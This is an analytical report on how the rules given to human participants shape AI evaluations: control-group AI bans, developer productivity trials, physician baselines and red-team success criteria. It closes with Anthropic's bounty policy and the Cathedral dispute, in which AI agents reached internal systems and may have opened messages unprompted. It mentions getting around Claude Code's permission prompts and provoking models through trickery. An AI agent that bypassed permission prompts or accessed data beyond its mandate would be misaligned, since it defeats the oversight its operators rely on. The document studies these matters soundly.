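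Flat pay can also distort the result even if nobody cheats. Paskov and colleagues noted that performance rewards make participants behave more realistically but also tempt them to cheat. Removing the rewards therefore gives people less reason to try. This probably affects the two groups unequally, because a bored participant can copy a good answer from a chatbot but may find nothing with a search engine. In Zhang's study, language models working alone often beat the novices using them, so copying would often have been a good strategy. The study had no bonus condition, so nobody can tell how much of the uplift came from low effort in the control group.

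Hong's participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the protocol. If completing the protocol meant attending until the end, the bonus didn't reward cheating on the tasks. But it might have discouraged participants from admitting they had cheated.

### Checking who complied

Hong's team recorded which programs and websites participants used on the supplied devices. Zhang's team recorded every message sent to a model through its platform, except requests to Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes reports. These records are good evidence of how the AI groups used AI, but much weaker evidence about the control groups, because control participants could use AI on their own phones.

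Hong and colleagues also asked participants about AI use in an exit survey. Of the 76 people in the control group, 65 said they had never used an AI tool during the study, two said they had used one once, and two said they had used one occasionally, in no more than a quarter of sessions. The other seven didn't answer. The researchers report the rate of AI use as 4 of 76, or about 5%. The rate is 4 of 69, or about 6%, among those who answered, and would be 11 of 76, or about 14%, if all seven who didn't answer had used AI.

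Like many participant rules, the survey question was vague. It asked whether people had "ever" used an AI tool "during the study". Taken literally, this includes their private lives for eight weeks, and it is hard to believe that 65 people, mostly undergraduates, went that long without using a chatbot for anything. The answer options referred to sessions, so many people probably thought the question was about their time in the laboratory, in which case someone who used ChatGPT at home could honestly answer "never".

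Excluding the four control participants who admitted using AI didn't change any of the trial's conclusions, and it couldn't have changed the main one. Five control participants completed the core tasks. Even if all four admitted users were among them, excluding those four would leave a success rate of 1 out of 72 in the control group, compared with 4 out of 77 in the AI group. A gap at least that large in AI's favor would still arise by chance about one time in five. Only undisclosed AI use could have made a bigger difference.

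The trial's per-protocol analysis selected participants mostly by attendance and did not consider whether they had followed the AI ban. To be included, participants had to use their assigned resources at least once and either attend at least 35 sessions or finish all five tasks. A control participant who asked a chatbot for advice every evening could still have qualified. The three people who decided whom to include didn't know which group anyone was in, which protected against favoritism but not against including people who had broken the ban.

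This definition changed whether the result for one task was statistically significant. In cell culture, 68.8% of the whole AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the whole control group, a difference just short of significance (P = 0.059). Among participants who met the attendance requirement, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant (P = 0.025). The ratio of the two groups' success rates rose only from 1.25 to 1.28. A reader who sees only the second result might think it excludes participants who broke the rules on AI use.

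Written answers in Zhang's study were about 38 words longer with AI than without it and contained more step-by-step lists, so the control participants probably weren't routinely pasting in chatbot text. This rough check can't detect participants who asked a chatbot which box to tick.

### Answers posted online

Zhang's team gave its question sets code names to make cheating harder. Even so, a few participants found questions from two public sets, LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, posted in full online.

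The control rules allowed web searches, so a participant who searched for a question and found a page with the answer did not break the published rules. But the study was supposed to measure whether novices could work out the answers themselves.

The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. They kept using LAB-Bench because participants could find very few of its questions, and they asked participants not to look at the answers. They were confident that participants complied, again because of the pay.

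Even willing participants could have had trouble following this request. They might have had to open a page to discover that it contained the answer, and by then they would have seen it. The request was also harder to apply to the AI group, because Deep Research could have found a posted answer and included it in a report without citing the source. But only two of the eight question sets had this problem, and the AI group did better on seven of the eight, so posted answers can't account for most of the uplift.

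### What the 4.16 means

Zhang and colleagues summarize their result by writing that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate. The number is actually an odds ratio. If p is the share of answers that are correct, then

odds = p / (1 − p)

With the rounded accuracy figures, the odds of a correct answer are 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053 without AI and 0.17 / 0.83 = 0.205 with it, an odds ratio of about 3.9. The published 4.16 comes from a statistical model and unrounded data.

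The AI group scored 17% and the control group 5%, so the AI group was about 3.4 times as accurate, with a lead of 12 percentage points. To be 4.16 times as accurate, it would have needed a score of about 21%. The odds ratio of 4.16 is fairly close to the ratio of accuracies here because both groups got most questions wrong. If the control group had scored 40%, the same odds ratio would put the AI group at about 73%, which is less than twice as accurate.

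Hong's main result is an odds ratio of 0.78, but it is very uncertain because only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

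The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In an analysis they chose after seeing the data, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. This is still well below Zhang's 3.4, and the lower end of Zhang's confidence interval corresponds to a ratio of about 2.4, so the two ranges barely overlap. The difference between the trials is smaller than their headline results suggest, but what remains is probably real.

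### Rules, tasks or people

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Hands-on laboratory tasks | Questions and coding problems |
| Participants | 153, mostly undergraduates | 10 with mostly non-science backgrounds, 47 with science or engineering backgrounds who could program |
| Who gets AI | Half of the participants throughout | The 10 alternate from task to task, while each of the 47 stays in one condition |
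| AI search summaries | Blocked | Participants avoid them with the "Web" tab |
| Asking people online | Forbidden | No published rule |
| Study outside sessions | Forbidden | No published rule |
| Performance bonus | None described, but a bonus for completing the protocol | None for most people doing written tasks |

The tasks are probably the main reason for the difference. A chatbot can answer a multiple-choice question by itself, but a person still has to do the lab work by hand. Both of Hong's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because videos show how to perform the physical steps. Changing the control rules would not remove this difference.

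The participants also differed in their experience with AI. Some of Zhang's had tested language models and written prompts for them, while Hong's had taken the four-hour course. In Hong's AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine, although much of their work involved judging things by eye.

Alternating between conditions could have made Zhang's measured uplift smaller, because a participant who learns some virology from a chatbot on Monday still knows it on Tuesday, when they have to work without one. Flat pay could have made the uplift larger, but neither effect has been measured.

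The best evidence that control rules matter comes from a long virology task in Zhang's study, for which the researchers gave both groups the key published paper. The control group scored 0.582 and the AI group 0.534, not a significant difference. AI gave an advantage on all the other question sets. Zhang and colleagues suspect that supplying the paper turned a difficult search into a reading exercise. The evidence is thin, because only about 15 people did this task and the researchers accidentally left out part of its instructions, but it suggests that one useful document can affect the results more than a few people cheating.

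Running Zhang's questions with Hong's supplied devices, blocked sites and ban on studying at home would show how much the rules contribute, and would be much cheaper than another eight weeks in a laboratory.

### What practitioners recommend

The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed proposed several ways to keep AI out of control groups:

- Supply restricted devices or block sites on the network.
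- Keep the groups apart, by scheduling them at different times or recruiting them from different places.
- Monitor the control group's use of AI and remove people who break the ban.
- Offer an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit to violations without penalty and researchers can exclude their data.
- Design incentives that encourage compliance, so that the study doesn't depend entirely on catching people.

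Hong's trial used supplied devices, blocking, separate spaces and monitoring. Hong is also one of Paskov's coauthors, so this doesn't independently confirm the advice. The published account doesn't describe an amnesty, though the exit survey would have been a natural place to offer one.

An amnesty for participants who broke the ban is hard to time. If researchers announce it at the start, the control group learns that it can cheat without penalty. Announcing it at the end avoids this at first, but online workers who take part in many studies will learn to expect it. An amnesty also won't draw confessions from people who don't know that they broke the rule. Asking about specific acts, such as reading the summary at the top of a search page, would probably identify more of these people than asking whether they "used AI".

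Removing control participants who break the ban can also bias the trial. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but people who cheat may be unusually stuck or unusually resourceful, so the control participants who remain are no longer a random selection.

Scheduling the groups at different times creates another problem, because the AI may change in the meantime. During Hong's eight-week trial, the AI group gained access to two newly released models. A control group that worked two months later might also use a different search engine.

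Several practitioners wanted standard control conditions for common settings, with a clear statement of which older technology the AI replaces. This would have made the two biology trials easier to compare. But a standard that allows "normal internet search" will include more AI each year, so measured uplift could fall even while chatbots improve. One practitioner called this kind of gradual shift a "boiling frog" problem. A standard that permanently excludes AI would avoid the drift, but it would compare chatbots with a web that fewer and fewer people use.

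### Online workers

Online studies can use few of these remedies because participants work alone on their own devices and never meet the researchers. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) uses the term "LLM pollution" for any involvement of language models in online tasks meant to measure human responses. This ranges from innocent uses, such as translating the instructions, to handing the whole study to an AI agent that operates the browser.

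Nobody has a dependable figure for how common this is. Xu and Malkin cite an earlier paper by Veselovsky and colleagues subtitled *Crowd Workers Widely Use Large Language Models for Text Production Tasks*, but "widely" doesn't give a rate. Estimates also differ depending on whether researchers use automated classifiers, behavioral signs or participants' own reports.

Xu and Malkin's experiment, described earlier, was too small to settle the matter. They flagged 8% of the people who hadn't agreed to avoid AI, which is compatible with a true rate of detectable use from about 3% to 19%. They flagged none of those who had agreed, but that is still compatible with a rate of up to about 7%.

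Reported rates also depend on the definition used. Translating the instructions with an LLM counts as LLM pollution but not as AI use under Xu and Malkin's definition, so two research teams could report different rates for the same workers. The figure of about 6% from Hong's exit survey isn't comparable with either, because it comes from supervised participants describing eight weeks under a ban.

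Researchers who rely on online workers may also use AI to fill in surveys. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers, asked respondents whether they had used generative AI to complete it. It also asked which signs had made them suspect AI use, which detection tools they had tried and when they considered AI use acceptable.

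## Participants' choice of tasks and the resources allowed to human comparison groups

A participant who fully obeys a ban on AI can still change a study's result by choosing what to work on, how hard to try or when to give up. The clearest example is a pair of trials that METR, which evaluates AI systems, ran with software developers. In the first, AI slowed the developers down. In the second, many developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and METR concluded that it couldn't trust the result.

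### The first developer trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and paid them $150 an hour to do work they already wanted to do, on projects they knew well. Each developer listed tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed".

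The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%.

The trial measured the effect of being allowed to use AI. Developers could choose how much to use it, and they used none in about 16% of the AI-allowed recordings that the researchers analyzed. In theory, permission to use AI shouldn't slow anyone down, because developers can stop using a tool that doesn't help. These developers may have kept using it because they thought it was helping.

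### What the ban covered

The written instructions for a "No AI" task banned "any AI tooling". In the paper, Becker and colleagues define the ban more narrowly, as covering generative AI, including autocomplete that runs on a language model. Participants could still use search engines and older kinds of autocomplete, although the researchers knew that search engines sometimes use AI.

This settles whether developers could use autocomplete, which "do not use AI" normally leaves unclear, but not whether they could read AI summaries in search results. The printed instructions also omit the exception for search engines, so a cautious developer might have avoided Google while a more relaxed one read every summary. The researchers may have explained the exception on the 30-minute introductory call.

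To check compliance, the researchers asked developers to record their screens. They labeled 128 recordings by hand and found AI use in 3 of the 54 where the rules forbade it, at least once apparently by accident. That is about 6%, but with so few recordings the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 15%, and a screen recording can't show someone using a chatbot on a phone. The recordings are still much better evidence than asking people afterwards whether they complied. As in the biology trials, secret AI use would tend to shrink the gap, so it is unlikely to explain the result.

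### Choices before and after the coin flip

Developers chose which tasks to list. The random assignment came afterwards, so leaving out a tedious task removed it from both conditions. The comparison remained fair but applied only to the kinds of tasks that developers listed. The researchers narrowed these further by asking for tasks of two hours or less where possible, and one developer described the result as normal work "sampled from the small end".

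Choices made after the assignment are riskier because they can make the two conditions differ. Developers could do their tasks in any order, so they might have saved the AI-disallowed ones for when they had the most energy. They could also decide how much to build. They wrote 47% more code per hour of predicted work when AI was allowed, but this difference was not statistically significant, and longer code doesn't necessarily do more.

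Developers had promised to complete every task but left 13 undone, seven AI-disallowed and six AI-allowed. Among developers who completed all their tasks, the slowdown was 21%, so the unfinished tasks don't explain the slowdown.

Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, 11 of them because the work turned out to be too hard. This is more worrying, since a task that is too hard without AI may be manageable with it. The developers told the researchers that the AI rule wasn't the reason, and the researchers reached the same conclusion after reviewing the tasks.

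The method of payment affects these choices too. Becker and colleagues considered a bonus for each finished task but worried that developers would split tasks up or lower their standards. Hourly pay avoids this, but it gives developers no financial reason to hurry, and they reported their own hours. Because the result is a ratio, adding 10% to every reported time would not change it, but padding one condition more than the other would. To check for this, the researchers used the length of the recordings instead of the reported times and found a slowdown of 25% instead of 24% on the same tasks.

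Effort is harder to check. Several developers said that being in an experiment sometimes led them to use AI where it wasn't productive. This might have contributed to the slowdown, but the data don't clearly show whether it did.

### The second trial

After the first trial, one developer said they were unlikely to take part again because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. This view became common. METR (2026) describes a second trial, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR again let developers choose their tasks before randomly deciding whether AI was allowed on each one, but it cut the pay to $50 an hour.

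| Developers | Hourly pay | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | $150 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | $50 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | $50 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include zero, so neither estimate on its own shows that AI saved time. METR thinks AI likely helped these developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because of what the developers said in conversation. But it considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

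The main reason is selection, both in who took part and in which tasks they submitted. An increased share of developers didn't want to work without AI half the time, so the study missed some of the people who expected the most from AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, adding, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

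These developers broke no rule, because the study let them choose their own tasks. They chose ones they were willing to do with or without AI. If AI would have saved the most time on the tasks they withheld, the study underestimates AI's benefit. METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound.

This conclusion depends on developers knowing where AI helps, and in the first trial they were wrong even about whether it helped overall. However, someone who expects a task to take 20 hours without AI and two with it can be far off and still be right that AI is faster. METR's conclusion is probably correct for such extreme cases, but it is less certain for tasks that developers withheld because doing them by hand would be unpleasant.

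The pay cut makes the problem harder to interpret. The 18 extra hours in that developer's example would earn $2,700 at the old hourly rate and $900 at the new one, assuming METR paid for all of them. METR attributes the selection mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI, based on interviews and surveys, but also thinks lower pay contributed. Because the tools improved and the pay fell between the two trials, comparing the trials can't separate the two causes.

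Some developers were also less likely to finish a task once they learned that they couldn't use AI, and one completed none of their AI-disallowed tasks. Abandoning tasks at this point is a worse problem than holding them back in advance, because the finished AI-disallowed tasks are no longer a random selection. If developers give up on the slowest ones, working without AI looks faster than it is.

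### What counts as time worked

By the second trial, many developers were using AI agents, which can work on a task for some time without supervision. Some developers did unrelated work while they waited and found it hard to report how long the original task had taken.

The first trial's instructions asked developers to count only "active time". That definition was adequate when developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for AI, but with an agent, they could interpret it very differently. If a developer spends five minutes writing a request, 50 minutes on other work, and ten minutes checking the agent's code, they could honestly report either 15 minutes or 65. METR considers its time measurements unreliable for people who run several agents at once.

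Some developers told METR that the quality of their code, or the amount of documentation and tests they wrote, differed between the conditions. These differences were possible because developers decided for themselves when a task was done, and comparing completion times doesn't account for them.

People may also get slower at working without AI as they lose the habit. One developer compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Becker and colleagues had already warned that skills might weaken this way, which would increase AI's measured benefit even if the AI stayed the same.

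METR is considering several new designs:

- Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding any, but it would lose the main attraction of the original design, which was that people did their own real work.
- Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks. It would probably make recruitment harder, since a developer might have to do the whole study without AI.
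- Shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, would keep the developers' choices but might make them more willing to comply.

The third option seems the best compromise, though it still depends on developers being honest about which tasks they leave out.

### Permission to stop and a missing instruction

In the biology trial by Zhang and colleagues, participants recorded their best answer every 30 minutes and could end a task early if they judged that they had made no "substantive progress" since the last checkpoint. A participant who had ruled out one wrong answer could justify either stopping or continuing. A tired participant had a reason to set a high standard for progress and stop, even where a more determined one might have used all the time available.

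This probably affects the two groups differently. Someone with a chatbot can nearly always get another suggestion, but someone with a search engine may run out of ideas. If control participants gave up sooner, some of the measured uplift came from persistence, which may be a real benefit of AI but is different from knowing more biology. The effect was probably limited, because control participants' scores hardly changed over time on most question sets.

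The researchers accidentally left an instruction out of the long virology task. That instruction accounted for three of the ten criteria they used to grade AI models on one part of the task, so they scored people on only the other seven.

Both groups of novices had the same incomplete prompt, so the omission doesn't obviously favor either group. But it makes comparisons between people and AI models unreliable for that part. Suppose a person and a model each satisfy six of the seven shared criteria, and the model satisfies none of its three additional criteria. The person scores 86% and the model 60%, although they did equally well on the shared criteria. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a strict comparison would require regrading the models on those seven criteria or collecting new data.

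### The conditions behind a human baseline

A human baseline depends on how long people had, what they could look up and how the researchers paid them. For example, a fixed fee per question rewards quick guesses, while a bonus for correct answers encourages people to take more care. Charts often show the baseline as a single number, so readers also need to know these conditions to judge what it means for an AI system to beat it.

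Researchers often don't report what resources they allowed human participants. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for AI models that work with images. Of these, 49 had a human baseline and 47 gave a score for it, but only one stated a time limit. Only one gave the screen resolution, which matters if the task is to spot a small detail in a picture. Some of the other baselines may have had no time limit, but a reader can't distinguish those from baselines with an unreported limit.

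For chemical and biological tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard that covers most of this. Developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. They should also describe the testing conditions, including the resources people could use, and any differences between the human and AI tests. Zhang's missing instruction is one such difference. If there is no human baseline, the developer should explain why.

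*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three AI companies' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. The companies reported many of the recommended details inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of the reports. The comparison covers evaluations in general, so it doesn't show how often the rules for human participants were missing.

### Doctors with and without references

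Microsoft's work on medical diagnosis shows how much one rule about resources can change a headline result. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult published cases into an interactive test. A doctor or an AI system starts with a short description of the patient, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to a diagnosis. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, got 80% right in a cheaper configuration and 85.5% in its most accurate one. The 21 physicians averaged 19.9%, so Microsoft claimed that its system was four times as accurate.

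The researchers told the physicians not to use external resources, including search engines, language models and other online sources of medical information. Their reasons were sensible: the cases were available online, so a search could turn up the answer, and some search engines show AI-written summaries. But the researchers acknowledged that practicing doctors look things up. The wording also leaves some doubt about whether the physicians could use a printed textbook, which is an external resource but, unlike the examples, isn't online.

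Physicians had no time limit and could order as many tests as they wanted, but the researchers also asked them to complete as many cases as possible. They averaged 36 cases each and 11.8 minutes per case. Physicians who ordered more expensive tests tended to be more accurate, though with a lot of variation. A physician who hurried to complete more cases may therefore have scored lower than one who took more time.

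*Science* published a later version of the work in October 2026, which included a second accuracy figure for physicians. According to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, physicians got 22% right without references and 36% with textbooks and internet search.

| | 2025 preprint | 2026 *Science* version |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO on the difficult cases | 80% or 85.5%, depending on configuration | 83% |
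| Physicians without references | 19.9% | 22% |
| Physicians with textbooks and internet search | Not tested | 36% |
| US emergency cases | Not tested | 80% for MAI-DxO, 47% for physicians |

The scores of the AI and of physicians without references barely changed between the versions, but letting physicians look things up reduced the AI's advantage from about 3.8 times to 2.3 times. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians, while 박 led with 3.7 times. Both figures are defensible for the difficult cases, but the Korean article's subheading also applied the 3.7 figure to emergencies, where the ratio was 1.7.

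The 14-point gain from references may overstate how much they help doctors think, because physicians who search the internet might find the published case, which the preprint's ban was meant to prevent. A fairer test would use unpublished cases and let physicians search freely. Even so, the AI's lead over these physicians is too large for the rule on references to explain. In the preprint, the best individual physician reached 41%, below GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, without Microsoft's additional system.

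The choice of physicians also affects the comparison. All 21 in the preprint were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and they would normally refer many such patients to a specialist. 박 reports that the news site TechCrunch made the same criticism of the *Science* version. Nori and colleagues ask whether the right comparison is an individual physician or a hospital team. The question is more pressing because their system has one language model play five doctors who debate the case before deciding what to do. The human physicians had no colleagues to consult, so a panel of specialists with access to references would be a closer match.

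## Scope and success criteria in red-teaming

In red-teaming, people attack the AI instead of competing with it, so their instructions need two more rules. A scope rule specifies which systems red-teamers may attack, when, and by what methods. A success criterion defines what result counts as a failure of the system. A red-teamer can meet the success criterion while breaking the scope rule, for example by copying a customer list from a server the company had declared off-limits. Someone who spends a day on the permitted chatbot and gets only refusals has stayed in scope but found no failure. People easily confuse the two rules because a developer can reject a report under either one.

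A vague scope rule can get a red-teamer arrested, whereas vagueness about what counts as success distorts the failure rate that researchers report.

### Loose and strict definitions of success

A red-teamer who is told to "get the model to give harmful advice" and earns a bonus for each success might submit a fictional villain's speech or a suggestion to skip breakfast. Both are arguably harmful advice, but neither is what the researchers wanted to find. A developer who wants a low failure rate might answer that advice is harmful only if it is accurate, complete and unavailable elsewhere. That definition excludes the breakfast tip, but also a reply that explains most of a dangerous procedure and makes one mistake.

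A rule that an attack must be "reproducible" needs to specify how many tries the developer will make, because a language model can answer the same message differently each time. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain message one time in 20. A red-teamer reports it, and the developer sends the message five times, planning to close the report if the model refuses every time. The chance of five refusals in a row is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the developer will probably close the report even though it is genuine.

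### Claimed and verified errors

Researchers can limit invalid claims by having other people check them, and then reporting two figures:

claimed error rate = errors the red-teamers report / all attempts

verified error rate = reported errors that reviewers uphold / all attempts

In *Adversarial NLI*, an early example from 2020, writers saw a passage and composed a statement meant to make a language model misjudge whether the passage supported it, contradicted it or did neither. If the model's answer differed from the writer's, it counted as a claimed error, though the writer could be wrong instead. Other people checked these cases and upheld roughly half of them. Dynabench, a research platform that collected data in a similar way, made the rate of verified errors its standard measure.

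A verified rate can still be too low, because checking only the claimed errors misses any failure that the red-teamer didn't recognize. The rate also depends on how many reviewers have to agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that red-teamers claim 200 errors, of which 100 are genuine, and that each reviewer independently upholds a genuine error 80% of the time and an invalid one 30% of the time.

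| Rule for three reviewers | Genuine errors upheld | Invalid errors upheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two must agree | 90 | 22 | 112 |
| All three must agree | 51 | 3 | 54 |

The stricter rule halves the verified error rate without any change in the model. It removes nearly all the invalid cases, but also about half of the genuine ones. A developer could describe either total as "independently verified".

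### More specific instructions in STAR

Researchers can also write narrower instructions in the first place. Google DeepMind tried this in a study by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, in which 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models. A computer assembled each set of instructions from a template with up to five parts:

- The rule in the safety policy that the red-teamer should get the model to break.
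- How adversarial to be (low, medium or high).
- A type of use to imitate, such as searching for information.
- A topic, which the red-teamer chose before starting.
- A demographic group to target, if the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes.

The researchers suspected that open-ended instructions lead people to attack whatever is familiar or easy. To test whether specific instructions gave better coverage, they compared STAR with two earlier collections that had used more open-ended instructions, one from Anthropic and one from a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. They also included real conversations that users had flagged because a model behaved badly. They sampled up to 4,000 conversations from each source and sorted them by theme into 20 clusters. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

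| Share of sampled conversations | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias and racism (two clusters) | 42% | 6% | 3% | 4% |
| Demographic hate | 10% | 9% | 4% | 2% |
| The source's three largest clusters | 56% | 52% | 43% | 55% |

The specific instructions clearly steered people toward the intended subjects. They didn't make the attacks more varied overall, since the three largest clusters held a slightly larger share of conversations in STAR than in the other two red-teaming collections. Weidinger and colleagues similarly describe STAR as giving more control over the target without more clustering.

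The collections also differed in their participants and target models, so this wasn't a controlled experiment. A fairer test would randomly give some red-teamers the template and others a general instruction, and have both groups attack the same model. The researchers acknowledge that they used existing datasets instead.

Specific instructions also limit the search to what the people writing them thought of. Advice and recommendations made up 30% of the conversations that users flagged but about 1% of STAR's. A cluster about images and software made up 13% of the flagged conversations and none of STAR's, partly because STAR's red-teamers couldn't upload files. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that expert red-teammers might treat such instructions as a starting point, which seems sensible, though that is a fairly vague rule too.

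### When reviewers read the rule differently

STAR's red-teamers first recorded whether they thought the model had broken the rule. Two other people then rated each conversation on a four-point scale from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken" and explained their ratings. If the two ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. Because reviewers saw every conversation, they could catch failures the red-teamer had missed.

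Their agreement was only moderate. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, it was 0.50. Some of the disagreement came from different readings of the instructions:

- Reviewers disagreed about whether a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes broke the rule.
- Some blamed the red-teamer when the model behaved well at first and produced harmful content only after pressure or trickery.
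- They also disagreed more when a red-teamer had told the model to adopt a biased point of view.

The second group's argument against counting provoked failures is odd, since the red-teamers' job was to make the model misbehave. But it would make sense if the aim were to learn how the model treats ordinary users. The researchers could have settled the question by stating in the rule whether provoked failures count.

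The choice of reviewer also affected the rate. For hate speech, reviewers who belonged to the targeted group judged the rule broken in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other reviewers. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For both rules combined, the rate among members of the targeted group was 45%. The paper gives the other reviewers' combined rate as 30% in one place and 39% in another, but 39% fits the separate figures much better.

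Weidinger and colleagues think members of a group are better judges of hatred aimed at it, partly because they recognize indirect references. A developer could reply that group members are oversensitive. The data can't show which view is right, because there is no independent record of which conversations broke the rule.

### What earns a reward

Bounty programs pay outsiders for finding flaws, so their success criteria also determine who gets paid. Anthropic's bug-bounty policy, dated May 7, 2026, covers the company's infrastructure and code. It requires a working demonstration of each flaw, and Anthropic may close "false-positive and/or theoretical reports" that come from automated scanners or AI. Jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules, are out of scope, so even a successful one earns nothing from this program. Anthropic asks people to email jailbreaks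 to a separate address.

The policy also temporarily changes which reports count. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, asks users for permission before it runs certain commands, and researchers had been looking for ways around this. While Anthropic worked on a general fix, it still welcomed reports but warned that "it is likely that reports will be closed as duplicates" if the fix would cover them.

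A duplicate normally means a second report of a flaw somebody else has already reported, but here the first report of a flaw can also count as one. Anthropic's position is reasonable, because the policy pays only once for several flaws with the same cause, and the company already knew about the cause. A researcher could fairly object that they had found a working flaw in a product people were using, and that nobody outside Anthropic could check whether the planned fix would cover it. The warning at least lets researchers decide in advance whether the work is worth their time.

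The policy is less clear about flaws that become public before their maker has fixed them. Under one clause, Anthropic will decide case by case whether to reward reports of such flaws if a fix has been available for less than seven days. Another excludes "widely publicized" flaws until a fix has been available for 30 days. If a fix came out ten days ago, the first clause seems to allow a normal reward and the second rules one out. Perhaps "widely publicized" is meant to be narrower than "public", but a researcher would have to guess how much publicity disqualifies a flaw.

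### The Cathedral dispute

In October 2026, a security startup called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral ran the test under Anthropic's program for outside researchers. The agents got in through other companies' software, which Anthropic used for sales, personnel and IT, and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed that they had entered a limited set of systems but said they never reached customer conversations, source code or the trained models.

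Anthropic then accused Cathedral of not fully following the bounty rules and not honestly disclosing everything it had done, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with best practice in security research.

The press accounts don't identify which rule Anthropic had in mind. If the May wording still applied in October, several clauses are relevant.

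The policy forbids researchers to exploit a flaw "beyond what is minimally required to reasonably prove" that it exists, which sounds like Cathedral's own standard. The same clause also requires them to avoid accessing any data the flaw exposes, and another forbids reading communications on Anthropic's systems unless the access is "inadvertent". The wording therefore favors Anthropic if Cathedral deliberately opened internal messages, since opening even a few would violate the clause on communications.

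Using AI agents makes "inadvertent" harder to apply, and the policy doesn't address cases where an agent opens a message that nobody at Cathedral told it to read. The people running the agent could call that an accident, while Anthropic could answer that they had sent it to look for a way in and were responsible for what it did.

The clause on motive is stricter still, requiring researchers to test for the "sole purpose" of finding flaws and reporting them to Anthropic. People familiar with the matter told 凤凰网 that Cathedral wanted to highlight the security problems facing leading US AI companies. Cathedral also sells security tools, so a famous target was good publicity. Read literally, the clause would exclude most security firms, since nearly all of them hope a good find will bring in customers.

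The policy's wording gives weaker support to the accusation about disclosure. Researchers must report any data they access inadvertently, but the policy doesn't explicitly require a log of everything they tried. So an incomplete account would clearly break the rule only if it left out access to data.

It is also unclear whether the software was in scope. The policy covers tests of "Anthropic's systems" without defining them, and a vendor's program that holds Anthropic's data might or might not count. The policy does offer $100, at Anthropic's discretion, for flaws that other companies fix in coordination with Anthropic, which suggests that other companies' software isn't entirely off-limits.

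The wording does give Anthropic "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith, and its promise not to take legal action depends on that judgment. Like the Gatekeeper in the AI-box games, Anthropic is a party to the dispute and has the final say on the rules. This protects Anthropic, but outsiders can't tell from its judgment whether Cathedral broke the rules. Chowdhary reported in late October that neither account had been independently settled and that Cathedral's report was still a draft.

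The two companies also disagreed about how much the attack had achieved, and Anthropic said that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. According to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), Anthropic also said Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the business tools. Both this and the "under 12 hours" figure could be true if Cathedral started timing when it changed targets. Anyone using the figure to judge what AI agents can do needs to know whether it includes the failed attempts.

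A red-teamer can break the rules and still find a genuine flaw, as happened here. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the report for *The Washington Post*, told the newspaper that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, according to 凤凰网.

### The Iowa courthouse

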